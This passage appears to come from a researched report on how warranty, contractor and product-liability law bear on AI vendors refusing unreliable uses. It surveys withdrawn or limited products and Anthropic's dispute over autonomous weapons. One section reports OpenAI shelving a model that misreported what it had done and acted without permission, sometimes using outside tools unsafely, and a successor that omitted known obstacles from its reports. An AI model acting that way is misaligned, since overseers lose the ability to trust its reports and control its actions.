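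Even after the warning, the hospital relies on the vendor for the figure of one in ten. If the real rate is three in ten, the hospital can argue that it accepted a smaller risk than it got, and that the vendor's figure was an express warranty. The vendor can also undo its warning. An engineer who says the next version has "basically fixed" the problem invites the hospital to rely on the vendor again.

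Patients may have a claim even when the vendor clearly warned the hospital, because a jury could find it careless to sell to a hospital that the vendor knew would ignore the warning. US courts have long recognised a related claim, negligent entrustment, against people who hand a dangerous object to someone they know is likely to misuse it. Courts disagree on how far this claim applies to ordinary sellers, and it is even less clear whether it could apply to software.

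A vendor that refuses to sell avoids these claims because there is no sale. Private companies can generally choose their customers, although discrimination and competition laws limit this freedom, and the US government can compel some sales under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A vendor could also sell the model for other work and prohibit unsupervised triage in the contract. But if the vendor learned that the hospital was breaking that term and did nothing, a jury might see its inaction as permission.

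### Computer chips and jaw implants

Manufacturers of electronic components refused high-stakes uses long before AI companies did. For decades, National Semiconductor printed a life-support policy on its data sheets. The company did not authorise customers to use its chips as critical components in life-support equipment, including surgical implants, without written approval from its president and general counsel. Texas Instruments adopted a similar policy, which requires officers of Texas Instruments and the buyer to sign a special agreement.

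Chip manufacturers limit medical uses partly for financial reasons. A chip that costs a few cents might go into a pacemaker, and one lawsuit could cost more than the manufacturer would ever earn from selling chips for pacemakers. The limits are also based on untested performance. A chip that runs for years in a washing machine might do equally well in a ventilator, but the manufacturer hasn't tested it there and doesn't control the ventilator's design. Manufacturers don't claim in these policies that the chips fail too often, and a customer can ask them for an exception.

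The policies assign responsibility better than they control where chips go. Distributors resell chips by the thousand, and the manufacturer may never learn that one has ended up in a medical device. Customers who ignore the policy will find it hard to argue that they relied on the manufacturer, but nothing physically prevents them from using the chip in one.

DuPont sold Teflon to Vitek, a small Houston company that used it in jaw-joint implants, despite having warned Vitek that it made the material for industrial purposes and did not test it for medical use. DuPont had also pointed to published reports of problems with Teflon inside the body and told Vitek to rely on its own medical judgment. The implants later broke up under the pressure of chewing, and the fragments led to severe damage to many patients' jaws. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and hundreds of patients sued DuPont.

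DuPont won repeatedly in federal court. In the consolidated case, *In re Temporomandibular Joint Implants Products Liability Litigation* (1996), an appeals court held that the supplier of a safe material with many uses is not responsible for a dangerous product that someone else designs with it. DuPont's warnings helped show that Vitek knew the risks, but they were not the main reason DuPont won. An AI developer should therefore be careful about relying on the case. A developer that sells access to a general model may resemble DuPont, but one that adapts the model for triage and helps install it has taken part in designing the final product.

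Winning the lawsuits was also expensive, and patients were harmed despite the warnings. In the early 1990s DuPont decided to stop supplying makers of permanent implants. Other suppliers also pulled back, and manufacturers of useful devices such as heart valves worried about running out of materials. The refusals worried Congress because only a few companies made suitable materials. It passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which protects suppliers of implant materials from most of these lawsuits and so weakened their legal reason for refusing to sell.

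### When the buyer is the government

US agencies that buy commercial products normally use the standard terms in clause 52.212-4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Contract Terms and Conditions* (2023). In paragraph (o), the contractor promises that the items are "merchantable and fit for use for the particular purpose described in this contract". The clause also applies to services, so whether a hosted model counts as goods may matter less, although paragraph (o) refers only to "items delivered".

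The government has been rewriting the FAR but has so far kept the warranty. The overhauled clause in the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2025) leaves paragraph (o) unchanged. The Department of War's *Class Deviation* has required its contracting officers to use the overhauled rules for commercial purchases since 1 February 2026. Officials are considering renumbering all the clauses, so this clause's number may change (*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026).

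The fitness warranty in paragraph (o) covers only the purpose "described in this contract," so an agency that buys a model to translate documents can't use that warranty to complain that the model chooses targets badly. A contract that simply allows any lawful use probably doesn't describe a particular purpose. The guidance in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Warranties* section also keeps the two conditions from the Uniform Commercial Code, that the seller knew the purpose and that the government relied on the seller's skill and judgment. An agency that overrode a contractor's written warning would have trouble showing that it relied on the contractor's judgment.

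Contractors can also negotiate the warranty away. The overhauled rules protect certain paragraphs of the clause from changes because they implement statutes, but the warranty paragraph is not one of them. An addendum to the contract takes priority over the warranty paragraph if the two conflict, so a disclaimer in the addendum would probably prevail.

Even if the warranty remains in force, the contractor's liability is limited. Under paragraph (p), the contractor does not owe consequential damages for defects in items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty says otherwise. The government can demand a repair, a replacement or a lower price. If a model sent a missile to the wrong building, those remedies would not cover most of the harm.

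Many military AI projects don't use these terms. The Department of Defense's *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024) describes the "other transaction", a legally binding agreement that is not a procurement contract. Congress created it to attract companies that don't normally work for the military. The FAR does not apply to it, so a prototype agreement includes paragraph (o) only if the parties add it. If the prototype succeeds, the Department can award either a follow-on production contract, which is subject to the FAR (Department of Defense, 2023), or a follow-on "other transaction", which is not. The warranty may therefore be missing when the system is least tested, and may never be added.

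A contractor also has less freedom to stop work for the government than for a private customer, because under the standard clause it must keep working during a dispute. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* applies this rule to Google's work on Project Maven, a military programme for recognising objects in drone footage. Thousands of employees wanted Google to cancel. Trope argues that, if the contract followed the usual rules, Google could not have stopped work while it pursued a claim, and that stopping would also have damaged the performance record that agencies consult when awarding new contracts. Google finished the contract and did not seek another for the project. A developer that will not knowingly supply an unsafe product, which Anthropic said was its position in 2026, should therefore write that limit into the agreement before signing.

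### Warnings and the contractor defence

People injured by military equipment can sometimes sue the company that made it. The Supreme Court set the most important limit on these lawsuits in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off Virginia but drowned because he couldn't get out. His father argued that the escape hatch was badly designed because it opened outward and water pressure held it shut. A jury awarded him $725,000.

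The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect in military equipment if it can show that:

- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met those specifications
- the contractor warned the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not

The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to determine whether a jury could reasonably have found for Boyle's father under this test. It required the warning because a contractor might otherwise do better by hiding a danger, since disclosing it could lose the contract and hiding it would bring no liability. Justice William Brennan dissented, objecting that Congress had repeatedly declined to give contractors such a defence.

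An AI developer could satisfy the warning condition by giving the government the kind of statement described for the customs model. The other conditions are harder to meet. In the Supreme Court's example, an officer orders ordinary helicopters by model number, and the manufacturer gets no protection because the government has no real interest in which way the helicopters' hatches open. An agency that buys access to a company's standard AI model is in much the same position. Reasonably precise specifications are also difficult to write for a model whose behaviour comes from training, although an agency could specify a maximum error rate and approve the tests.

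When the defence applies, it weakens the developer's legal reason to refuse. Once the government has approved the design and heard the warning, the developer can sell an unreliable weapon with little fear of lawsuits over its design. The Court predicted that contractors facing liability would either decline to build what the government wanted or charge more, and it wanted to avoid both results.

### Software under the new EU rules

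Warnings protect sellers less in the European Union. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. American courts are still arguing about whether software is a product, but the directive settles that question for claims brought under it. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity.

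Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient could use it but the hospital could not use it to recover its own losses. The patient would have to show that the model was defective, that they were harmed and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the vendor was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. They can also presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

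The vendor can't exclude this liability by contract. The directive's introductory text adds that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. A mistake by the hospital also doesn't reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the vendor may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital. A vendor that discloses its test results and then sells the model for unsupervised triage would therefore be in a weaker position in Europe than in the United States.

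Instructions still matter, because judges consider how a company presented its product and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. If a vendor sells a model for summarising records, clearly excludes triage, and has no reason to expect that use, it could argue that a hospital's secret use of the model for triage was unforeseeable. If the hospital has already announced its plans, that argument will probably fail, and refusing the sale is much safer.

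### Why a blanket disclaimer is different from a tested limit

Most AI products come with a general notice that the output may be wrong and that users should check anything important. Lawyers have good reasons to write such notices, since a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all, and a broad disclaimer covers failures nobody anticipated.

A general warning that a model can make mistakes, worded the same for writing a birthday poem as for diagnosing a heart attack, doesn't help a hospital decide whether to use the model. The warning would be just as true of a model that missed one patient in 10,000 as of one that missed one in ten. Customers see the same words on products that work well, so they learn to ignore them. A company may also undermine its own warning by advertising the model to doctors.

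Disclosing a limit found in testing gives the hospital a reason to change its plans. The vendor would say that this version missed 20 of 200 urgent cases when used without a nurse, that it should not work unsupervised, and that it was not tested on children. This statement is also better evidence in court than a general notice, because it shows exactly what the hospital knew when it went ahead.

One objection to testing is that it creates evidence against the vendor. A company that never measured its miss rate has no damaging report for a patient's lawyer to find, and the defence in *Boyle* requires contractors to disclose only the dangers they know about. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the company to write a broad disclaimer and skip the tests.

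This advice is riskier than it sounds. Ignorance is no defence to a breach of an implied warranty, and European patients won't need to prove that the vendor knew anything. In a negligence case, the failure to run an obvious test may be the best evidence of carelessness. Still, the law often lets vendors save money by knowing less, especially where a disclaimer is likely to hold. Customers can counter that incentive by refusing to buy without test results.

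A vendor might reasonably disclaim untested uses in general and, in the same contract, list the tasks its model has failed. But if it already has those test results, it shouldn't use the general disclaimer in place of the list.

### A reason to refuse, but little power over the buyer

Warranty law supports a developer that refuses a sale because its model can't do the job. The developer has a familiar commercial reason to refuse, since the product would be unfit for a purpose the developer knows about. This reason is strongest when the customer depends on the developer's advice and outsiders could be hurt, and weaker when an expert customer has read the test results and agreed to bear the loss.

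But the warranty exists for the buyer's benefit, so the buyer can give it up. A hospital that wants the model despite the warning can offer to take it "as is", and neither side then has a reason under warranty law to call off the sale. The patients may object, but they usually learn about the arrangement only after something has gone wrong. If the developer still refuses, it has no right to stop the hospital from using another developer's model. A regulator might be able to stop it, since some triage software needs approval as a medical device.

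A developer that runs its model on its own computers has more control after the sale than a shopkeeper does. It can cut off a hospital that breaks the terms, if the contract allows it, while a shopkeeper can't take back a pair of walking shoes when the buyer sets off up a mountain.

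## Which AI products have been withdrawn or limited as unreliable, and did the limits hold?

Several companies have withdrawn an AI product, or switched off part of one, because it was unreliable. Others have kept selling theirs and relied on written instructions about how customers should use them. Withdrawing products or disabling parts of them has worked better, although most of the companies that did so gave up little.

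### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

In January 2023, two months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI released a free tool that guessed whether a person or an AI system had written a text. According to OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the tool caught 26% of AI-written texts in the company's own test and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written texts. It was very unreliable on passages shorter than 1,000 characters and did much worse in languages other than English. OpenAI advised users not to base decisions mainly on it.

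Suppose a university had run 1,000 essays through the tool, 100 of them written by AI and 900 written by students. At those rates, it would have flagged 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the students' own, so about three-quarters of the accused students would have been innocent.

OpenAI withdrew the detector on 20 July 2023, citing "its low rate of accuracy". But the company had published the detector's error rates on launch day and announced no worse ones when it withdrew it. OpenAI had released the detector partly to find out whether such an imperfect tool was useful, and six months later it seems to have decided that it wasn't.

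OpenAI could easily enforce the withdrawal because the tool ran on its own website, but this did not stop teachers from using detectors sold by other companies. Turnitin, whose software many universities use to check for plagiarism, had added a detector in April 2023 and said that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of documents. Vanderbilt University switched the detector off that August. It calculated that even a 1% error rate would have meant about 750 false accusations among the 75,000 papers it submitted to Turnitin in 2022.

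OpenAI later had a more accurate method and held that back too. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company could add a hidden statistical pattern to ChatGPT's writing, and that detection of the pattern was 99.9% effective on long enough texts, according to internal documents. In a company survey, nearly a third of ChatGPT users said the technology would put them off. OpenAI also worried that it would stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Low accuracy was a real problem with the first detector, but OpenAI also had other objections to detecting AI text.

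### Microsoft stops selling emotion recognition

Microsoft's Azure Face service analyses photographs of faces for other companies' software. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that the service would no longer infer people's emotions, or attributes such as age, gender and hair. According to Canal Meio, Natasha Crampton, then the company's chief responsible AI officer, cited a "lack of scientific consensus on the definition of 'emotions'", doubts about whether the inferences hold across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns.

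Crampton's first reason resembles the argument that nobody can read criminality from a face. If scientists can't agree on what an emotion is or how it shows, nobody can supply the right answers for an accuracy test. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the research in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019) and found that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and often scowl for other reasons. A program could therefore recognise every scowl and still be a poor judge of anger.

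Microsoft closed the feature to new customers immediately and to existing customers on 30 June 2023. It continued to sell face recognition and required customers to apply for access and describe their purpose. This lets the company refuse a bad use before it starts, but it depends on customers describing their plans honestly.

The withdrawal was narrower than many headlines suggested. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* points out that it applied only to the Azure Face services. Fortune (2022) reported that Microsoft would still use the technology in accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app that describes the user's surroundings for people with impaired vision. A mistaken guess about a friend's mood does less damage than one about a job applicant's, so a company concerned about harm from errors could reasonably make this exception. The exception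 is harder to reconcile with the scientific objection, which applies equally to both uses.

Not all competitors followed. Amazon's face analysis service kept labelling faces as happy, sad or angry. Amazon notes in the documentation that the label describes a person's appearance and that customers should not use it to determine how the person feels.

### OpenAI shelves a whole model

OpenAI's most recent withdrawal was of an unreleased model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due to replace GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's coding tool, in October 2026. OpenAI confirmed to Reuters on 28 September that it had cancelled the launch.

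Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model had become worse in two ways. It was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Zeff paraphrases Jain as saying that the model wasn't reliable enough to release safely. In a statement to reporters quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, Jain also said the model was less lazy than its predecessor and better at finishing difficult jobs without help.

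This complaint is broader than one about a high error rate on a single task. An agent that finishes a job but misreports how it did so makes its owner's checks less useful, whatever the job. If a triage model misses patients, a hospital could keep a nurse in the process, but supervision works less well when the model misreports its own work. That is a good reason to withhold the model from everyone instead of excluding particular uses.

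OpenAI could enforce the limit easily because it only had to leave the model unreleased. But it kept releasing other models. It published safety results for a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October (*Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary of the November results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which measure whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

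That fault is similar to one of those that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from meeting OpenAI's standard. It may be much milder in GPT-6.2, and a company can reasonably accept a small regression in a model that is otherwise no worse. But Jain's statements in September described the faults without giving a failure rate or a threshold, so outsiders can't use them to judge whether GPT-6.2 met the same standard or OpenAI lowered it.

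### Axon keeps face recognition off police cameras, then tests it

Axon, the American company that makes Tasers, also sells body cameras to police forces. When it set up an ethics board in 2018, a coalition of civil rights groups told the board in a letter published by EFF (2018) that live face recognition on body cameras was "categorically unethical to deploy" because it would discourage people from speaking and gathering freely, especially at protests. The coalition added that the technology would never be perfectly accurate.

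After a year of work, the Axon AI Ethics Board concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use" on body cameras. It was particularly concerned about unequal accuracy across races and genders. Axon agreed in June 2019 not to sell the feature. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, mentioned both "serious ethical concerns" and technical limitations, and limited the promise to "at this time", Complex reported.

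The board did not decide whether face recognition on body cameras could ever be justified. It had begun to discuss the question and planned to return to it if the technology became more reliable and equitable, according to Policing Project's *Leading producer of police body cameras agrees to keep face recognition off*. The board asked for far greater accuracy but didn't specify an error rate.

Axon therefore had no agreed test to pass before it reversed its decision, and the board could not make it wait. In June 2022 nine board members resigned because Axon had announced plans for drones armed with Tasers. They included Barry Friedman, a law professor at New York University who had chaired the board. In December 2025 the company began testing face recognition cameras with the police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn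 cameras* that Axon had paused in 2019 because the technology "was not ready for responsible use" and that the company was now resuming its evaluation.

The trial was a fairly well-designed test of reliability. Up to 50 officers wore the cameras, and the software compared the faces they recorded with a watch list of 6,341 people and a separate list of 724 people wanted on serious charges. Police1 reports that the officers would not know when the software found a match, and that staff would check its accuracy afterwards at the station. Hospitals test sepsis models silently in the same way. The trial also took place in Edmonton in December, in poor light and extreme cold, which a laboratory test might leave out.

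Such a trial can show that most alerts are false even when the error rate is low. If each of 50 officers passed 200 people a day who were on neither list, and the software wrongly matched one face in 1,000, the force would get ten false alerts a day. The number of correct alerts would depend on how often wanted people walked past, which might be less than once a day.

Some people objected to the scanning itself, and no accuracy result could resolve that objection. A critic quoted by Biometric Update complained that cameras introduced to watch the police would now watch the public and scan passers-by without their knowledge or consent. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police force's privacy assessment only on the day the force unveiled the trial, according to an Edmonton Journal report quoted in Pixel Envy's *Edmonton Police Preempt Privacy Commissioner in Facial Recognition Bodycam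 Deployment*. Friedman told the Associated Press, in a story carried by the Daily Herald, that nobody should use technologies with such costs and risks without a clear indication of their benefits. Smith replied that the trial was "early-stage field research" and not a product launch.

Axon can fairly say it kept its word, since it had promised only to wait. The civil rights groups had asked it to refuse permanently, but its refusal lasted six and a half years.

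### Amazon's confidence threshold

Amazon tried to make police use of Rekognition, its face recognition service, more reliable by giving advice. Rekognition gives each possible match a similarity score and by default reports matches that score above 80%. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the default setting to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and the service wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested.

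Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. It first said that police should use a threshold of at least 95% and later recommended 99%. It also reported that its own test at 99%, on a much larger collection of photographs, had produced no false matches. Amazon's objection had merit, although its advice had not reached every police customer.

A score of 99% is also easily mistaken for a 99% chance that the two photographs show the same person. The ACLU's test compared 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photographs, which is about 13.4 million comparisons, so its 28 mistakes amount to roughly two per million. Yet about one member in 19 was wrongly matched, because each face was compared with so many others. A police force that searched a database of millions at the same threshold would get many more false matches per search, so a vendor should state the database size along with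 any threshold it recommends.

Amazon could have made 99% the minimum confidence threshold for police accounts on Rekognition, but it left the setting to its customers. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, it stopped police from using the face comparison feature for a year. IBM had left the facial recognition business over human rights two days earlier. Amazon said the pause would give Congress time to pass rules for the technology. It did not say that Rekognition was inaccurate, and it let organisations that look for missing and trafficked children continue to use the service.

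Congress passed no such law. The moratorium originally had an end date, but in May 2021 Amazon extended it "until further notice". It covers only the comparison of faces, however. In January 2024 the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting a project with Rekognition to find images containing things such as nudity, weapons and explosives, and Amazon said that this did not break the moratorium.

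### Falling error rates in NIST's tests

Face recognition, the technology Axon and Amazon were arguing about, was improving quickly. NIST has tested software from many developers for over two decades, using photographs it does not release. In 2014 the best software failed to find the right person in about 4% of searches of a large collection of portrait photographs. The failure rate of the best software fell to 0.2% by 2018 and to about 0.1% by the mid-2020s.

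In December 2019 NIST reported on 189 face recognition programs from 99 developers. When comparing two photographs to decide whether they showed the same person, many programs gave false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. The most accurate programs tended to have smaller gaps, and in some searches of large databases NIST could detect no difference. A critic who objected only to unequal accuracy in 2019 would have needed to name the product, and would now need to check whether the objection still applied.

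These results are good evidence that face recognition has become reliable for some tasks, such as comparing a traveller with a passport photograph. They don't transfer easily to policing. NIST's lowest error rates come from well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, while police often have a blurred frame from a shop's security video. And if the culprit isn't in the database, a search can still return the closest faces, all of them belonging to innocent people.

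Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face recognition search matched grainy video of a shoplifter with his old driving licence photograph. Williams had not been in the shop. By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. It had also found 15 police departments that arrested people based on a match without other evidence linking them to the crime, though many of those departments had rules describing a match as only a lead. Better software would make false matches rarer, but officers might then check matches even less because they would have less reason to expect a mistake.

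### Clearview's disclaimer in an Ohio murder case

Clearview AI sells police forces a search engine that compares a photograph with billions of pictures collected from the internet. The company advertises accuracy above 99%, based on NIST's tests. It also tells customers that a match is not definitive, that they must confirm it by other means, and that the results are not for use as evidence in court.

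Police in Cleveland, Ohio, used Clearview after Blake Story was shot dead in February 2024. Video of the killing did not show the gunman's face clearly. Six days later, another camera recorded a man who police thought resembled the gunman. A Clearview search of that image led them to Qeyeon Tolbert. They obtained a warrant, searched the place where he was living and reported finding a gun. Prosecutors charged him with murder.

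The defence argued that the police had not told the judge who issued the warrant that the identification came from Clearview, or that Clearview disclaimed such a use. In January 2025 the trial judge, Richard McMonagle, excluded the evidence from the search. The prosecutors appealed to Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals. Ohio allows such an appeal only if prosecutors certify that the ruling has left them no reasonable chance of a successful prosecution, so the case depended on the gun.

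The appeal concerned whether the police had given the issuing judge enough honest information to justify a search. An appeals court could decide that they had without disagreeing with Clearview's disclaimer, for instance because the affidavit contained other evidence. A company can't determine by contract what a court will admit, but it can put a warning on record, which a defence lawyer can then use to show what the police knew.

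Clearview did not enforce the limit itself and would have had trouble doing so, because it can see that a detective has run a search but not what the detective later writes in an affidavit. The disclaimer had no effect until a defence lawyer and a judge acted on it nearly a year after the search, and they could do so only because the prosecution had reached a stage where the warrant could be challenged. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, often before that stage.

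### A risk score used for sentencing

Courts have also had to decide what to do when officials use a tool for a purpose its designers did not intend. COMPAS is a commercial program that uses criminal records and a questionnaire to estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), designed it to help prison and probation services choose treatment and supervision.

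Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin in 2013 to two charges involving a car used in a shooting. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the score, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that nobody could check how the secret formula had produced the score, and that the score described groups of similar offenders, not him.

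In *State v. Loomis* (2016) the Wisconsin Supreme Court let the sentence stand. It held that judges may consider the score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community. Any report containing the score must also warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the formula secret
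- nobody had yet completed a study of its accuracy on Wisconsin's population
- some studies had raised the question of whether it rates minority offenders as high risk disproportionately often
- its makers did not develop it for sentencing

The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

The evidence about COMPAS's errors was already in dispute. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had labelled about 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, against 23% of white defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both statements can be true when one group is rearrested more often than the other, and statistics can't determine whether fairness requires equal error rates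 or equally predictive scores.

The court's limit is almost impossible to enforce. If a judge reads a high score and then explains the sentence by the seriousness of the crime, nobody can tell whether the judge has complied with the ruling in fact or only on paper. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this.

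The designer's view had more effect in another Wisconsin case that ProPublica described. Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools. After seeing his high COMPAS score, a judge rejected his plea deal and sentenced him to two years in prison. Zilly's lawyer called Tim Brennan, the creator of COMPAS, who testified that he had not designed it for sentencing. The judge cut the sentence to 18 months and said that the original one would probably have been shorter without the score. But Brennan told ProPublica that he had gradually softened his opposition to its use in courts. His company had not refused to supply courts, so the limit depended on judges remembering what the tool was for.

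### Human review in today's usage policies

The companies that sell general-purpose models now place similar conditions on their customers. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars tailored medical or legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also bars customers from automating important decisions without human review in areas such as credit, employment, housing, insurance and medicine. Under Anthropic's policy of September 2025, a qualified professional must review advice or decisions about individuals in law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing before they take effect, and the customer must disclose that it used AI. These rules apply to consumer services but not to dealings between businesses. Google's policy of December 2024 forbids automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in similar areas unless a person supervises them.

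These clauses look like reliability-based limits, since a model that never made mistakes would have less need for a doctor's review. The companies' stated reasons are less clear. Anthropic cites an elevated risk of harm in areas that matter to public welfare and social equity. OpenAI lists automated decisions under a principle about people's ability to make choices about their own lives, which is a moral reason. Google's clause appears in a list of prohibited uses with little explanation. None of the three clauses gives an error rate or names a test result that would make review unnecessary.

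OpenAI was more direct in its March 2023 policy, where it explained that its models were not "fine-tuned" (given extra training) to provide medical information or legal advice, and told customers never to use them to diagnose or treat serious conditions. That reason stopped applying to medical uses as the company trained its models on medical questions and launched ChatGPT Health. A requirement for professional review can outlast such a change if it is based on people's rights rather than on what a model was trained to do.

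The companies look for breaches with automated classifiers, which scan prompts and answers for signs of prohibited use, and with staff who review some of what the classifiers find. They can restrict or close an account. This works when the text shows the wrongdoing, such as a request for help writing malicious software. The companies' public reports on enforcement are mostly about hacking, fraud and propaganda. A missing human review doesn't show up in the text. If a lender sends the model an applicant's details and asks whether to approve the loan, the request looks the same whether a loan officer studies the answer or a program automatically sends out the rejection.

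Breaches therefore tend to be discovered when someone else catches the mistake. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judges have since found invented citations in hundreds of other cases. Many of the filings came from people representing themselves, with no professional to review what the model wrote. Others came from lawyers, who may not have broken a clause that only requires a professional to be involved. Opposing lawyers check each other's citations, but a rejected job applicant has no similar way to find out that nobody read the application.

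A model developer could copy Microsoft's approach and make customers apply before they use a model in these areas, or require customers to keep records of each review and open those records to audit. Either would cost money and drive some customers to competitors.

### Which limits were kept, relaxed or ignored?

| Limit | Evidence published with it | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text detector | Error rates of both kinds | Switched off | Kept, though rivals sold detectors |
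| Microsoft's emotion inference | Scientific objections, no error rate | Removed from Azure Face | Kept, with an exception for accessibility |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Description of two faults | Not released | Kept, but a successor followed within two months |
| Axon's body cameras | Ethics board's report, no target error rate | Feature not sold | Relaxed for a trial in 2025 |
| Amazon's 99% threshold | The company's own test | Advice in the manuals | Ignored by at least one police customer |
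| Amazon's police moratorium | None, as it was a pause for legislation | Contract terms | Extended in 2021, for face comparison only |
| Clearview's court disclaimer | None specific to court use | Warning to customers | Ignored by police until a judge excluded the evidence |
| COMPAS at sentencing | Little on Wisconsin offenders | Written warning to judges | Allowed, with restrictions that are hard to check |
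| Human review of AI decisions | None | Account monitoring | Mostly unknown, though courts have caught many unchecked filings |

Companies kept the limits they could enforce by withholding a product or feature. They also lost little by doing so. OpenAI's detector was free, emotion inference was a small part of Microsoft's business, and OpenAI had a better model ready within weeks of the date planned for GPT-6.1 Astra. Axon, the company that revisited its decision, had given up a feature that police forces wanted.

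The limits that existed only in writing failed for practical reasons rather than bad faith. The people who wrote them were far from the people who had to follow them, and a detective with a promising match or a lawyer with a deadline had little to gain by stopping to check. Where a warning had an effect, as in Cleveland and in Paul Zilly's case, someone with a strong interest in exposing the error had a lawyer and a hearing.

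None of the companies stated in advance what error rate would end its restriction. OpenAI never needed to, because it did not revive its detector. The omission mattered for Axon, because critics could argue that its Edmonton trial was premature but could not cite a standard that the technology had failed to meet.

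## What happened when Anthropic refused autonomous weapons as beyond its model's reliability?

Like Axon, Anthropic never said what error rate would lead it to lift its limit on autonomous weapons. But Axon could reconsider without a deadline, while Anthropic's customer, the US Department of War, gave the company three days to drop the limit and barred it from defence work when it refused.

### From contract terms to a ban

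US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its policy for ordinary customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

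Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two written limits, because it couldn't see what the Department typed into Claude and couldn't alter a model or shut it down once the Department was running it. At first the Department didn't treat the limits as a security problem. While they were in force, it granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Department's AI platform. The Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

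Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he said, the Department would designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work. The Department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He pointed out that the Department was threatening to label the company a danger while also treating its product as essential, and he offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

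The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under section 3252 of the military code, which covers national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers government information technology more broadly. Anthropic received the notice on 4 March. That same day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Department, told Amodei in an email about a new draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

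In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company would challenge the designation and keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the changeover. Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026) that it had to bring one case in California and another in Washington, DC, because it was contesting designations under two separate laws.

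### Both kinds of reason for both limits

Anthropic's public statement gave each limit its own main reason, but the court record shows that the company had a secondary reason for each.

| | Fully autonomous weapons | Mass surveillance of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Main reason in public | Today's AI systems are not reliable enough | It is incompatible with democratic values, and the law has not caught up with AI |
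| Secondary reason | Machines lack the judgement of trained troops, and proper oversight does not exist yet | Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended |
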